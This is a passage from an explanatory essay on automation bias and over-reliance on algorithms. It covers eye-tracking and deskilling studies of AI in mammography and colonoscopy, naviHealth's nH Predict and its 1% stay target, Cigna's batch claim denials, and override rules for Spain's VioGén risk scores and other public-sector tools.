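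An eye tracker recorded where the readers looked. On the cancers the AI had missed, they made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. In some cases, fixations were shorter, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. The conference abstract attributes the shorter fixations to the AI's false alarms, but AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, which covers the later journal article, attributes them to the missed cancers.

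This is direct evidence that readers looked less, but the fixation rate fell by only about 6%, while the detection rate fell by nearly half. A small loss of attention could matter a great deal if it happened where the cancer was, and an average over the whole case would not show that. Alternatively, readers may have noticed the cancer but taken the absence of a mark as evidence that it was harmless.

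Every reader used the AI in the second round, so another possible explanation is that readers had become more reluctant to recall patients by then. That would make them both miss more cancers and clear more healthy women. On healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the share that readers correctly cleared did rise, from 21% to 39%. The AI may have caused this reluctance. In one example that AuntMinnie describes, it marked three regions of a normal mammogram but scored them only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked a suspicious region without AI, but only two did so with it, perhaps because the low scores reassured them.

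Radiologists can sometimes look less at parts of an image without becoming less accurate. Gommers and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tracked the eyes of radiologists who read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. With AI, the radiologists looked longer at the suspicious areas it flagged and less at the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. They also became about 4% better at ranking cancers above healthy cases, with no difference in reading time, as Hall (2025) reported. Hospitals buy the AI to direct radiologists' attention in this way, but radiologists may miss a cancer in an area it leaves unmarked.

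### Looking without seeing

Eye tracking cannot show whether a person has understood what they looked at. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier experiments in which some people opened all the information they needed to see that a machine was wrong, then followed it anyway. Researchers call this "looking but not seeing". It is the clearest case of over-reliance that cannot be explained by a wish to save effort, because the person has already made most of the effort.

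Their own experiment used simple alerts instead of scans. They asked 120 medical students to prescribe drugs in nine invented cases, each with one dangerous mistake in the list of medicines. Students missed 49% of the mistakes without alerts and 8% with correct alerts. When the software failed to flag the dangerous drug and raised a false alarm about a safe one, they missed 78% and withheld the safe drug in 64% of cases. The researchers had told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the drug reference, which was available in the same program.

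Lyell and colleagues expected complicated cases and interruptions to make reliance worse, but neither had a measurable effect. A simple cost-benefit account would also predict more missed mistakes in complicated cases, because a longer list of symptoms, test results and medicines takes more effort to check. The students may already have been checking so little that they could not cut back much further on harder cases. They also received two cinema vouchers for taking part, and no patient depended on their decisions.

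Showing people why an AI reached its answer might help them spot its errors. Pesapane and colleagues tested this by giving radiologists deliberately altered AI advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that readers followed the wrong advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first. When they read the image first, they still abandoned a correct first impression in 33.9% of cases. Heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI roughly halved both rates. Among junior readers who saw the advice first, the rate fell from 41.7% to 20.0%.

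Reading first therefore gave less protection than one might hope. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, since some readers who saw the AI first would have made the same mistake alone, but a third is a high rate of reversal for people who had already found the right answer. Pesapane still recommends reading first to trainees in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, calling it the "cheapest available protection" against anchoring on somebody else's answer.

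Language models give doctors a written argument instead of a mark on an image, and there is still little direct evidence on how doctors respond to it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which physicians using an advanced language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses when the model was wrong. This extends the finding of automation bias beyond images, but a single trial of diagnostic reasoning cannot show how doctors behave after using a model every day for a year.

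### When the AI is switched off

Evidence of deskilling has to come from work done without the AI. The best-known study is of colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and a higher rate is associated with better cancer prevention.

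Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen during examinations. From then on, the date of the appointment determined whether the AI was on. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, while doctors got used to the system. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

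Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After it was introduced, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 examinations done without it (22.4%). The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is uncertain.

The design is weak because other things also changed between autumn and winter. Patients in the later period were younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, which should have lowered the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should have raised it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. The researchers could not adjust well for why patients had come, because the reason was missing from the records for more than a third of them. They also had no comparison group of centres that continued without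 AI over the same months, so they could not tell whether detection would have fallen that winter anyway.

The effect on patients is less clear than the headline figure suggests. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed, from 0.062 before to 0.063 after, and doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight after. The study gives no sign of a difference in these rarer findings, but it was too small to rule one out.

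Several groups of doctors wrote to the journal in response. In one letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may have moved their effort to other parts of the examination, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They said this would be harmless as long as hospitals preserved the skills needed when AI is absent or wrong. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov pointed to an eye-tracking study in which AI reduced how far doctors' eyes travelled across the image, and suggested that doctors were waiting for the AI to mark the image instead of searching it themselves. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and could not settle the question. Others have been less careful, including van Zyl, who calls the study the first real-world documentation of AI-induced deskilling in clinical practice.

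"Deskilling" may also be the wrong word for what happened. People with decades of practice are unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma in three months, especially when they still did almost half of their examinations without AI. It seems more plausible that they got used to searching less carefully with AI and carried the habit over to the days without it. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and that he suspected over-reliance. If this explanation is right, searching less carefully may have begun as a sensible way to save effort, but it was no longer sensible when there was no AI to rely on.

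*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) examines how well doctors find polyps after they stop using AI. In Norway, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

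| Doctors in the Norwegian trial | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group became significantly worse after losing the AI. There is also no good evidence that the inexperienced doctors kept their gain. Three of them, all with below-average detection rates at the start, did few examinations in the last phase, which pushed up the group's overall rate. Adjusting for differences between doctors removes almost all of the rise. Some doctors improved and others got worse, with six of the 13 finding fewer polyps after the AI was removed than before it was introduced.

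This is evidence against lasting deskilling, but it does not contradict the Polish result. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the doctors in their own study had stopped using it. The effect may therefore fade once the AI is gone. Their estimate for experienced doctors is also too imprecise to rule out a fall from 28% to about 23%. Mori worked on both studies, so the differing results do not come from rival research groups.

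A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues likewise found no decline in unaided detection after the introduction of AI. Doctors who already had high detection rates improved faster. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this "a reassuring signal". Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, and this could hide a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Long-term loss of skill among practising doctors is a reasonable worry, but nobody has demonstrated it yet. There is much stronger evidence on how wrong advice affects doctors while they are using AI.

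### What patients gain

Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. That gain is larger than the drop they found in unaided examinations. A hospital that always uses the AI might therefore find more adenomas overall, even if its doctors get worse without it, as long as the system doesn't fail.

But the two figures may not be independent. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors in the trials may also have done worse in the examinations without AI, which would exaggerate its benefit. If the whole 6-point drop applied in the trials, the real gain would be only about 2 points. A study of 17,604 colonoscopies, *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, found a difference of about that size, 29.5% with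 AI and 27.3% without. The match may be a coincidence, since trials and everyday practice differ in many ways. The extra adenomas were mostly very small, and AI did not significantly change the detection of advanced ones.

Prospective studies of mammography have found that AI-assisted screening detects more cancers with less work for radiologists. Pesapane describes a study, published a week after Taib and colleagues' article, in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists. He also notes that older computer-aided detection systems spread widely in the United States before studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not show the expected benefit.

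Suppose an AI marks 90 of every 100 cancers, and readers detect 32 percentage points fewer of the ten it misses, as they did in Taib and colleagues' study. Readers would miss about three more cancers as a result. The AI would more than make up for these if its marks helped readers find at least four extra cancers among the other 90. In that study's test set, the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers because the researchers had chosen the cases that way. At that rate, the same drop in detection would make readers miss about 11 more cancers in every 100, and the AI would have to help much more with the rest.

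Inexperienced doctors may gain the most from AI, but they may also be the ones who most need to learn. In the Norwegian trial, AI helped only the inexperienced doctors, and in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, inexperienced radiologists did worst when the AI was wrong. A hospital that gives trainees AI from their first day gets better results immediately, but the trainees may never develop the independent judgement that partly protected senior readers from the AI's errors. Studies of practising doctors cannot settle this, because they don't show whether trainees will acquire that judgement in the first place.

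### Who gets the blame

A radiologist also has to think about being sued. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025) asked members of the public to act as jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. These jurors were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had flagged the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too.

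The radiologist's loss from an error, L in the earlier inequality, depends on whether the AI flagged the spot. Suppose that missing a cancer is as bad for the radiologist as losing 500 minutes if the AI didn't flag it and 1,000 if it did, and that recalling a patient for another test is as bad as losing 10. Recalling the patient is then in the radiologist's interest when the chance of cancer is above 2% without a flag, or above 1% with one. A radiologist who believes that a spot has a 1.5% chance of being cancer will recall the patient to avoid blame if the AI flagged it, but won't if the AI didn't.

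So the threat of a lawsuit encourages doctors to check, but unevenly. It gives them a strong reason not to dismiss the AI's warnings and a weaker one to search for what the AI has missed, which is where Taib and colleagues found the largest loss. Dratsch suggested that making users feel accountable for their own decisions could reduce automation bias. It may, but if a court would judge doctors more harshly for disagreeing with the AI, this accountability encourages them to agree with it. The evidence on how courts would judge them comes from mock jurors, though, and in a real court expert witnesses would argue over whether the AI's warning deserved to be taken seriously.

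### Planting known errors

Airport security deals with the problem of rare errors by using software that projects images of weapons into X-rays of real passengers' bags, then tells screeners whether they caught the weapon. The same idea would work for mammograms in principle. A screening programme could mix in old cases with a known cancer, hide the AI's mark, and tell readers afterwards whether they had found the cancer.

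The extra work could be modest. Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 mammograms a year, of which 30 show cancer, and the AI misses three of those. Three such cases a year are far too few to keep the radiologist alert or to measure how well they catch what the AI misses. Adding 25 planted cases would raise the number of cancers without an AI mark from three to 28 and increase the reading load by only half a per cent. The programme would have to make the planted cases look like ordinary ones, including the patient details, and remove them before anyone sent out results.

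The flight-simulation experiments give a reason to doubt that more errors would be enough. People whose system left them a steady seven malfunctions every ten minutes did no better than people whose system left them two. Changes in reliability helped, so a programme might do better to plant cases in irregular bursts than at a steady rate. But the participants in those experiments were not explicitly told about the failures they missed. Screeners are told about theirs, and Shaw and Nave's participants followed wrong answers less often when they received feedback along with pay. Telling readers about each planted cancer they missed may therefore matter more than the number of cases planted.

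Nobody can plant an adenoma in a live patient, so for colonoscopy van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the AI off. But doctors in the Polish study worked without AI in 648 of the 1,382 examinations included after its introduction, and detection had fallen in those 648. If the fall was real, practice without AI did not prevent it. Van de Sande and colleagues also recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately, which would at least let a hospital notice such a fall and tell the doctors concerned.

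## Health insurance reviewers, algorithms and targets

According to press reports, managers at naviHealth, a company that manages patients' care for health insurers, judged staff by how closely they agreed with an AI. No manager judged the doctors in the studies described above this way.

naviHealth works for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the government's health insurance for Americans aged 65 and over. The government pays the insurer a fixed amount per member, so the insurer keeps what it does not spend on care. naviHealth began working for UnitedHealth Group's plans in July 2019, and UnitedHealth bought the company in May 2020. Much of the work concerns skilled nursing facilities, which provide daily nursing or rehabilitation after a hospital stay. In 2022 an average stay in one cost traditional Medicare about $14,650, compared with $1,907 for 30 days of home health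 visits, according to *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), by the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

### What nH Predict estimates and who acts on it

naviHealth's software, nH Predict, compares a patient with similar earlier patients. It estimates how many days the patient will spend in the nursing facility, how much therapy they will need, how far they will recover and where they will go next. A lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges that the comparison draws on a database of 6 million patients, as The Hospitalist reported.

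The company described the procedure most fully in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing with sworn statements from naviHealth managers. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, follows the patient through the stay and uses the prediction to help choose a date for reviewing whether the patient still needs the facility. On that date the coordinator collects the patient's records and either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director, who is a physician. Coordinators cannot deny care. naviHealth has about 1,500 coordinators for these reviews and 122 medical directors, who also decide on requests for admission.

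The coordinator therefore reviews the machine's prediction, and the medical director provides the hierarchical validation. The prediction can affect the outcome even if the medical director never sees it, because it influences when a case comes up for review and may influence whether the coordinator refers the case.

### The 1% target

*Denied by AI*, a 2023 series by the health news outlet STAT, reported that naviHealth had set an overall target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the days that nH Predict projected. It also reported that employees risked dismissal if they did not follow the projections almost exactly. Former employees said this was true even when Medicare's coverage rules justified the extra days. The series drew on internal documents and interviews. The lawsuit also alleges that naviHealth disciplined staff who departed from the predictions.

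For a predicted stay of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. The target covered stays overall, so short stays could offset long ones, and the company as a whole could have met it without cutting anyone off early if the predictions were right on average. A single coordinator has far fewer patients and is much more likely to miss the target by chance. Suppose that patients' real needs vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of eight days. The average stay would exceed the prediction by more than 1% about once in 50 times across 10,000 patients, but about four times in ten across 100 patients, even if the coordinator judged every case correctly. A coordinator who wanted to be confident of meeting the target would have to shorten some stays.

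STAT (2023) also reported that in 2021 naviHealth employees complained that their superiors were blocking their attempts to override the algorithm and pay for longer stays. Several cases involved patients who still needed daily infusions to treat infections. These employees were still checking the predictions and had concluded that some were wrong for particular patients. STAT's reporting is therefore better evidence of pressure to comply than of people accepting predictions unchecked, although employees who expect to be overruled have little reason to look closely at the next case.

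### UnitedHealth's answer

naviHealth told Ross and Herman, the reporters on the STAT series, that it decides what to cover by Medicare's rules and the terms of each patient's policy. Its statement said that the prediction tool "is not used to make coverage determinations". The company described the tool as a guide that helps it tell providers and families what sort of assistance a patient may need, and it has said that the lawsuit has no merit.

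In the 2026 filing, UnitedHealth Group repeated that only medical directors deny care, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient individually without relying on nH Predict. New medical directors train for eight to twelve weeks. The company offered documents to show that the directors' pay does not depend on how many requests they approve or deny. It added that coordinators set the review dates by their own clinical judgement, whatever the software predicts.

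UnitedHealth's lawyers objected to handing over the coordinators' performance metrics. They argued that coordinators cannot deny care, so their metrics could not show that medical directors relied on nH Predict. In making this argument, they neither confirmed nor disputed the 1% target. Even if only medical directors sign denials, a target for coordinators could still affect which cases reach them, and much would then depend on how independently the directors review those cases.

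The lawyers claimed more about medical directors' use of nH Predict than their witness did. They wrote that medical directors "have never relied on nH Predict" to deny admissions, citing a sworn statement by Allysia Druga, a naviHealth vice president. Druga did say that naviHealth does not use the tool to deny care. But in the paragraph they cited, she said that from 2019 until May 2023 the procedure was for staff to run an nH Predict report when they referred an admission request to a medical director. She did not say what the medical directors did with the reports.

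### The care coordinator's choice

Suppose nH Predict predicts that a patient will leave on day 17, but the coordinator thinks the patient needs another week. Approving the week adds seven days to the coordinator's total. With 100 patients and an average predicted stay of 16.6 days, the 1% margin is just under 17 days, so two such approvals use up most of it. If STAT's account is right, a manager can see any excess in the figures and may discipline the coordinator for it.

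Referring the case carries less risk. If the medical director wrongly ends coverage, the patient either pays for the extra week or goes without it. The medical director made the decision, and the company may never learn of the mistake unless the patient appeals, which few do. In 2022, patients in Medicare Advantage plans appealed fewer than 10% of denied requests for care, according to the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The lawsuit alleges a rate of 0.2%, The Hospitalist reported, though the two figures may cover different kinds of denial.

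Suppose a successful appeal is as bad for the coordinator as losing 500 minutes, the same as a missed error in the accounts office. If 10% of wrongly denied patients appeal and all of them win, the average loss from a wrong denial is equivalent to 50 minutes. If 0.2% appeal, it is equivalent to one minute. Approving the extra week is in the coordinator's interest only if the trouble over the target is smaller than this average loss. Unlike the accounts clerk's quota, which made checking more burdensome, this target penalises the coordinator for acting on what a check finds, so it could discourage checking even if checking took no time.

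The employer's incentives also differ, because the accounts office loses money when its clerk passes a wrong invoice, while an insurer that wrongly ends a nursing stay saves money, at least until a court or regulator intervenes. The patient bears the loss. The government's inspector general has warned that insurers have a particularly strong incentive to deny this kind of care. So UnitedHealth may not have wanted its coordinators to override the predictions more often.

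### Why successful appeals do not give the error rate

The share of appealed denials that are reversed does not show what share of all denials were wrong. The lawsuit alleges that nH Predict has a 90% error rate on the grounds that about nine in ten appealed denials are reversed. Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 denials, patients appeal 20 of them, and 18 appeals succeed. At least 18 denials were probably wrong, but the appeals don't show whether the other 9,980 were. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and some appeals succeed because a doctor sends records that the first reviewer never had.

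A random sample of denials gives a better estimate. The inspector general examined a sample of requests that Medicare Advantage insurers had denied in 2019 and found that 13% of them met Medicare's rules. An error rate of 13% is compatible with a very high success rate on appeal. For example, if patients appeal 100 of 1,000 denials and win 90, the overall error rate is 13% if 40 of the other 900 denials are also wrong. But the inspector general's figure covers many insurers and kinds of care, and does not measure how often naviHealth's decisions to end nursing stays were wrong.

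Neither figure measures the accuracy of nH Predict. A forecast of 17 days can be a good average for a group of similar patients even if some of them need 25. The mistake is treating that average as a limit for each patient.

Insurers can also reduce the number of successful appeals without greatly reducing their errors. In December 2022, UnitedHealthcare staff discussed using machine learning to flag cases that patients were likely to appeal. According to an internal email, the aim was to make the correct decision early and so avoid an appeal and a reversal. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations suspected that the company might be concentrating on denials likely to be appealed rather than on wrongful denials generally. If so, the errors that nobody appeals would remain, and reviewers would learn of even fewer of their mistakes.

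### Denials at UnitedHealthcare

The subcommittee's majority staff obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS for their report, *Refusal of Recovery*. They found that UnitedHealthcare denied 8.7% of requests for admission to facilities that care for patients after a hospital stay in 2019, and 22.7% in 2022. Its overall denial rate hardly changed, going from 7.3% to 7.6%.

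| Type of facility | Denied in 2019 | Denied in 2022 | Extra denials in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 1.4% | 12.6% | about 31,300 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 43.6% | 71.4% | about 18,100 |
| Long-term acute care hospital | 53.7% | 83.7% | about 2,800 |

UnitedHealth's witness swore that naviHealth uses nH Predict only for skilled nursing facilities. But about 40% of the extra denials were for the other two types of facility (last column, calculated from the staff's figures), so something else must have raised denials there. The figures also count refusals to admit patients, while the 1% target concerned how long patients stayed once admitted.

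The staff found notes to a 2022 presentation in which a coordinator "completes nH Predict to determine optimal" placement after a hospital stay. UnitedHealthcare replied that the notes were wrong if they implied that the algorithm decided on admissions.

They also found that UnitedHealthcare had tested a different model that sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed human review. Reviews became faster and denials rose. According to the company's minutes, denials rose because reviewers found evidence against approval that the first review had missed. That may be true, in which case the model made checking more effective. But one would also expect more denials if the software drew reviewers' attention more to reasons for denial than to reasons for approval, and the minutes alone aren't enough to determine which happened.

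CVS reviewers could see the results of predictive tools on claim files, but CVS said it did not direct them to read those notes or base their evaluations on them. The staff called the data troubling whether machines or people made the denials, and did not claim to have shown that nH Predict caused them.

### The Lokken case in 2026

Patients and the families of deceased patients filed the lawsuit, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, in November 2023. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two contract claims survived. They concern whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its insurance documents that "clinical services staff" and physicians make decisions about care.

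In March 2026, a magistrate judge rejected UnitedHealth's argument that the coordinators' metrics were irrelevant (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026). The company must produce documents going back to November 2017 on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about care after a hospital stay. The judge did not rule on whether nH Predict decides coverage.

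Those documents may not show how much pressure staff felt. A UnitedHealth personnel director said under oath that managers' notes are not part of the personnel files, which generally leave out informal reprimands. The Senate staff had also warned that informal pressure on employees was unlikely to appear in official communications.

The plaintiffs are seeking to represent other members of UnitedHealth's plans. In May, the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) moved their deadline for expert evidence on that question to September 14. In August, UnitedHealth asked to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that the request came too late. The dispute matters because the plaintiffs claim, among other things, that members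 overpaid for insurance that promised human review. On that theory, the missing review is a loss even for a member whose denial was correct.

### Cigna's batches of denials

The insurer Cigna is a simpler example of sign-off without checking. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica, 2023) describes a system called PxDx, which compares the code for a test or procedure with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna will pay, and marks the claim for denial if they don't match. Cigna's doctors then signed the denials in batches. ProPublica reported that they denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

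Cigna replied that PxDx is simple technology for matching codes, not AI, and that it speeds up payment to doctors. It also argued that these reviews take place after treatment and so do not deny anyone care, but a patient may still have to pay the bill.

PxDx is a fixed matching rule that does not learn from data or predict anything. It is relevant here because doctors signed the denials. A computer can compare two codes more reliably than a doctor can, so a doctor adds something only by asking whether a particular patient needed the test even though the codes didn't match. That requires opening the patient's file, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds. At five minutes a claim, the same denials would have taken 25,000 hours. For cheap tests, such a review could easily cost more than paying the bill, so Cigna had a reason to skip it. But Cigna was then automating the denials while a doctor's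 signature implied that someone had exercised medical judgement.

### Rules that require a human decision

Since January 2024, Medicare rules have allowed a Medicare Advantage insurer to refuse care in a nursing facility only if the patient does not meet traditional Medicare's criteria for it. In a February 2024 memo, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, added that AI may "assist" in predicting how long a patient will stay, but insurers must base their decisions on the individual patient's circumstances.

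These rules don't prohibit a 1% target, but an insurer breaks them if it ends coverage just to meet the target while the patient still qualifies. CMS planned to have physicians re-examine some denied requests in its 2024 audits, but the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations doubted that this would catch many wrongful denials, because the criteria leave so much room for interpretation. The subcommittee recommended that CMS make insurers adopt internal rules to keep predictions from influencing reviewers, who might otherwise face pressure to "rubber-stamp" them. CMS had already declined to make insurers report which software they used in a decision, saying the benefit did not justify the extra effort.

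California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits AI and other software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other qualified professional must decide, after considering the patient's history and circumstances. A doctor who signs a batch of medical-necessity denials unread would violate this. But SB 1120 sets no minimum time for a review and does not stop an employer from judging reviewers by how often they agree with the software. It is also unlikely to help most people in naviHealth's position, since federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage. Arizona's HB 2175, passed in 2025, requires a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually and use independent judgement. It specifies more about what signing a denial requires than SB 1120 does, but it does not restrict performance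 targets either.

In 2025 CMS announced WISeR, a pilot in which private companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments under traditional Medicare in six states, starting in January 2026. A licensed clinician must make the decision to deny a request, but the companies gain financially from denials because CMS pays them a share of the spending they avert, adjusted for their performance on quality measures.

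## Police and welfare offices where overriding needs a reason

A rule can require a person to decide but still make it much easier to agree with the software than to disagree. Spanish police work under such a rule when a woman reports violence by her partner or former partner. Software called VioGén estimates the risk that he will attack her again, and an officer then keeps or changes the estimate. Officers reportedly keep it about 95% of the time.

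### From the questionnaire to the score

Spanish police have used VioGén since July 2007. By early 2025 they had made more than 7.1 million risk assessments with it, according to the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad (2025), the branch of the Interior Ministry that directs the police. VioGén's current protocol took effect on 30 June 2025.

An officer fills in the form, never the woman herself, and is supposed to compare her account with those of witnesses, relatives and the man. The version police used from 2019 has 35 indicators, listed in the ministry's manual, the Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de procedimiento 2020 VPR5.0-H y VPER4.1* (2020). They include physical violence, recent threats, extreme jealousy, whether the man is under 24 and whether the woman thinks he could kill her. The software gives each answer a fixed weight, adds up the weights and converts the total into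 a risk level. It doesn't learn from its results. Since 2019 a second calculation has checked cases with a medium score or lower for signs of lethal violence, and raised the risk level of some.

The level determines how much protection the woman gets. Each of the four levels (low, medium, high and extreme) has mandatory measures, according to *Datos estadísticos* (2026), the official VioGén statistics for May 2026. Under the rules in force after 2016, women at low risk got occasional phone calls, those at medium risk got occasional police checks on their home and workplace, and those at extreme risk got permanent surveillance. In May 2026, the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2026), Spain's official gazette, still described the assessment as a way to grade the police response.

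### Who may change the score

*La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, a book by the system's developers from around 2018, describes the last step of the assessment. The software shows a summary of the answers and the risk level, and the officer states whether they agree. An officer who disagrees chooses another level and gives reasons.

The book mentions no limit on the direction of the change, but the 2020 manual and the 2025 protocol allow officers to correct the result only upwards. The protocol also requires them to base the change on signs that the form's indicators do not capture. A good argument for the restriction is that an officer who disbelieves a woman should not be able to lower her score. One woman told the auditors whose work appears below that an officer called her a liar, and that she waited at the station until four in the morning to report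 to somebody else. But the restriction also means that an officer who thinks a score is too high has to accept it.

Raising a woman's risk score creates work for police. Under the 2025 protocol, they must reassess a low-risk case within 90 days if no court measures are in force, a medium-risk case within 30 days and a high-risk case within seven. Moving a woman from low to medium therefore means about 12 reassessments a year instead of four, and moving her to high means about 52. Police must also notify the judge and the prosecutor if a follow-up assessment raises the level, but not if the level stays the same. Much of this work falls on the specialised unit that protects her, not on the officer who took her complaint. In some places one officer is assigned to more than 100 women, a police union said in The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*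 (2024).

A judge deciding on a restraining order could catch a risk score that is too low, but the score arrives with the police report and can influence the decision. In 2016 VioGén rated the risk to Stefany González Escarraman as negligible. The judge refused her a restraining order, citing that score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. About a month later, her husband killed her. Her family won a case against the state in 2020.

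### The cost of an override

For the accounts clerk in the first section, a check at 95% accuracy prevented an average loss of 20 minutes and took 10. Suppose that overriding the AI also costs the clerk j, which covers writing down the reasons, defending them to a supervisor and doing any extra work that follows. The clerk pays j only when a check finds an error, so it comes off the loss that the check avoids. Checking pays when

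(1 − r) × d × (L − j) > c

With r = 0.95, d = 0.8, L = 500 and j = 300, the left side is 0.05 × 0.8 × 200, or 8 minutes. The check still takes 10 minutes, so the clerk stops checking, and would do so for any j above 250 if the other values stayed the same.

This clerk would still correct an error they happened to notice, because 300 minutes of trouble is better than a loss of 500, but would stop looking for errors. The clerk could truthfully tell a manager that they correct every mistake they notice. They would knowingly let a wrong invoice through only if j were above 500.

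Three hundred minutes is a long time to spend on a written reason, though. If an override took only a 20-minute note, the benefit of checking would fall from 20 minutes to 19.2, and the clerk would keep checking. So having to write a reason does not explain much by itself. It matters when the reviewer had little to gain from checking anyway, or when an override also brings extra work, an argument with a supervisor or blame if it turns out to be wrong.

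An office could try to balance the requirement to justify overrides by requiring a reason for accepting as well. If writing that reason takes k minutes, the condition becomes (1 − r) × d × (L − j + k) > c. To get the clerk with a j of 300 to check again, k would have to be more than 50 minutes for every accepted invoice, five times as long as the check itself. The clerk would also soon have a standard sentence to paste in. Making overrides easier takes less staff time than requiring a reason for every acceptance.

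For a Spanish officer, j is probably mostly the extra protection work. The officer's loss from accepting too low a score is harder to judge. A killing would be terrible for any officer who had dealt with the woman, but it is rare. The ministry told The New York Times that about 0.03% of the 814,000 women reported as victims since 2007 had been killed after an assessment. An officer who followed the software may also be blamed less. Susana Pavlou, who co-wrote a European Union report on VioGén and similar police work, said the algorithm "kind of absolves the police of any responsibility" for assessing the situation.

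### Polish job centres and the UK Home Office

From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer-scored interview to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could move someone to a different group, but Jędrzej Niklas, writing for the research group AlgorithmWatch in *Poland: Government to scrap controversial unemployment scoring system* (2019), reported that they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. He attributed this to lack of time, fear of supervisors' reactions and a belief that the computer was objective. In the terms used here, lack of time raises c and fear of supervisors' reactions raises j, while the belief that the computer was objective concerns r and may be a mistake.

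Polish clerks changed results less than a fifth as often as Spanish officers did, even though the officers can change a score in only one direction. But it is hard to say how many of the Polish results were wrong. A woman's risk score is a forecast, so later events can confirm or contradict it. The Polish groups were administrative categories, and a clerk might accept one that seemed debatable because no fact could show whether it was right.

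The UK Home Office uses a tool called IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) to recommend which migrants' cases officials should act on. Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained internal documents about it and publicised them in 2024. According to the group, officials must explain in writing why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. The Home Office says that officials review every recommendation.

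By this arithmetic, a short explanation would probably make little difference to an official with a lot to lose from a mistake. But a migrant who doesn't know that software recommended action is unlikely to complain about the recommendation. Suppose the official therefore loses only 260 minutes from a wrong acceptance, instead of 500. At 95% accuracy, a 10-minute check then saves an average of 10.4 minutes if overriding needs no written explanation, but only 9.6 if it needs one that takes 20 minutes to write, so the explanation is just enough to stop the official checking. The rule could have this effect, but we can't tell from the rule alone how often officials accept IPIC's recommendations, or how often they are right to.

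### What a 95% acceptance rate can mean

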